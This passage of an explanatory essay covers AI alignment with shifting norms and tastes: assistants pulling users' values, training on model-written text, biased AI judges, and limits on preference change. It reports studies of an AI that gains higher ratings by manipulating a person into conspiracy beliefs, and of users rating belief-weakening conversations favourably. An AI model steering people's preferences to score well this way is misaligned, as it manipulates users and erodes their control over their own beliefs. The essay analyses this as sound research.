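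*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines this risk with a mathematical model. Each person has an assistant that gradually learns her values and pulls her towards what it has learned, while changing circumstances require her to adapt. Let α be the strength of the pull and λ the speed at which the assistant updates. If circumstances change at a steady pace, and friends and chance have no influence, the equations imply that she lags 1 + α/λ times as far behind those changes as she would without the assistant. With α at 0.10 and λ at 0.05, she lags three times as far. If the assistant never updates, the lag keeps growing. The model assumes that circumstances determine which values serve people best, which is less plausible for greetings than for some other norms.

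Text from before chatbots gives the developer examples that AI could not have influenced, but it becomes dated and doesn't cover how to cite a chatbot. Recent text known to be written by people reflects current usage, but checking who wrote it takes a lot of work, and people who write without AI help may still use words they picked up from a model.

Even a small share of human text can pull a model toward human usage. In Hardt's analysis, if each round of training uses 10% new human text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human usage halves about every seven rounds. If the developer also keeps all the text from earlier rounds, the gap shrinks far more slowly, and the total number of rounds eventually has to grow about a thousandfold for each further halving. Both results assume that human usage stays the same.

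New human judgments keep the judge's standard close to what people accept now, as long as the raters work unaided. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. Those people often adopted the suggestions and felt more confident, though they worked no faster. When the assisted labels were used as an answer key, the models' scores rose significantly. Unaided judgments are harder to get now that many raters have a chatbot open. Such judgments could help the developer in the example find and correct her judge's bias, but they wouldn't stop the drift by themselves, since her surveys were accurate in every round.

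Using several judges helps if their biases partly cancel. If the average bias fell from 0.05 to 0.02, the norm would move by 0.18 instead of 0.45. But AI judges tend to share errors, so the gain may be smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. Liapis and Panagopoulos also see value in having people write with a variety of models. Using several judges makes grading less consistent, however, since two of them may give the same letter different scores.

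Where a community recognises an authority, graders can follow the written rule until that authority amends it, so each change has a clear date. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose that schools, courts and journals ask where an AI-generated wording came from, and what it would replace, before they put it into a template or marking scheme. But amendment is slow, editors can be out of touch with current usage, and some conventions, such as greetings, have no authority to amend them.

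The developer should follow the manual for citations. For greetings, she should train on fresh, unaided judgments and use the old answers only to measure how far the norm has moved. If it has moved a long way, she should check her judge for bias before concluding that people changed their minds.

### When a system shapes one person's tastes

When one person's taste sets the standard, the system may change that taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one 100. If the AI maximises the sum of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, it does best to convert him whenever it has at least three chances to show him a theory, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it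 would get by showing him none.

Grading by Bob's original preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a believer, the AI will keep trying to make him believe even after he has changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious allows the AI to act only if Bob would like the result at least as much as if it had done nothing, whichever preferences he might come to have. In this example, that rule prevents the AI from acting at all.

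The problem is harder to detect when the standard is one person's taste than when it is a convention. If a model persuades one lawyer that "Hey Judge" is polite, her colleagues can correct her. If it gives Judge Alvarez a taste for its sonnets, they are then good presents for her, and nobody else's opinion shows otherwise. We could tell from her earlier ratings that her taste had changed, but that wouldn't prove there was a problem, because she may have learned to enjoy sonnets by reading good ones.

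A developer also can't rely on people's ratings to expose bad influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes rated conversations favourably even when the conversations risked weakening their control over their own beliefs or choices. A model trained to predict people's preferences sometimes favoured such replies too.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in one step and in total. The example of the lawyers' letters shows why both limits matter. The norm never moved by more than 0.045 in a round, so a limit of 0.05 per round would never have applied, but the norm would have exceeded a total limit of 0.10 in the third round. For tastes, a fixed limit could also prevent a change that a person wants. Someone who asks an AI model to teach her to enjoy poetry is asking it to change her preferences, and she should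 be able to raise the limit herself.
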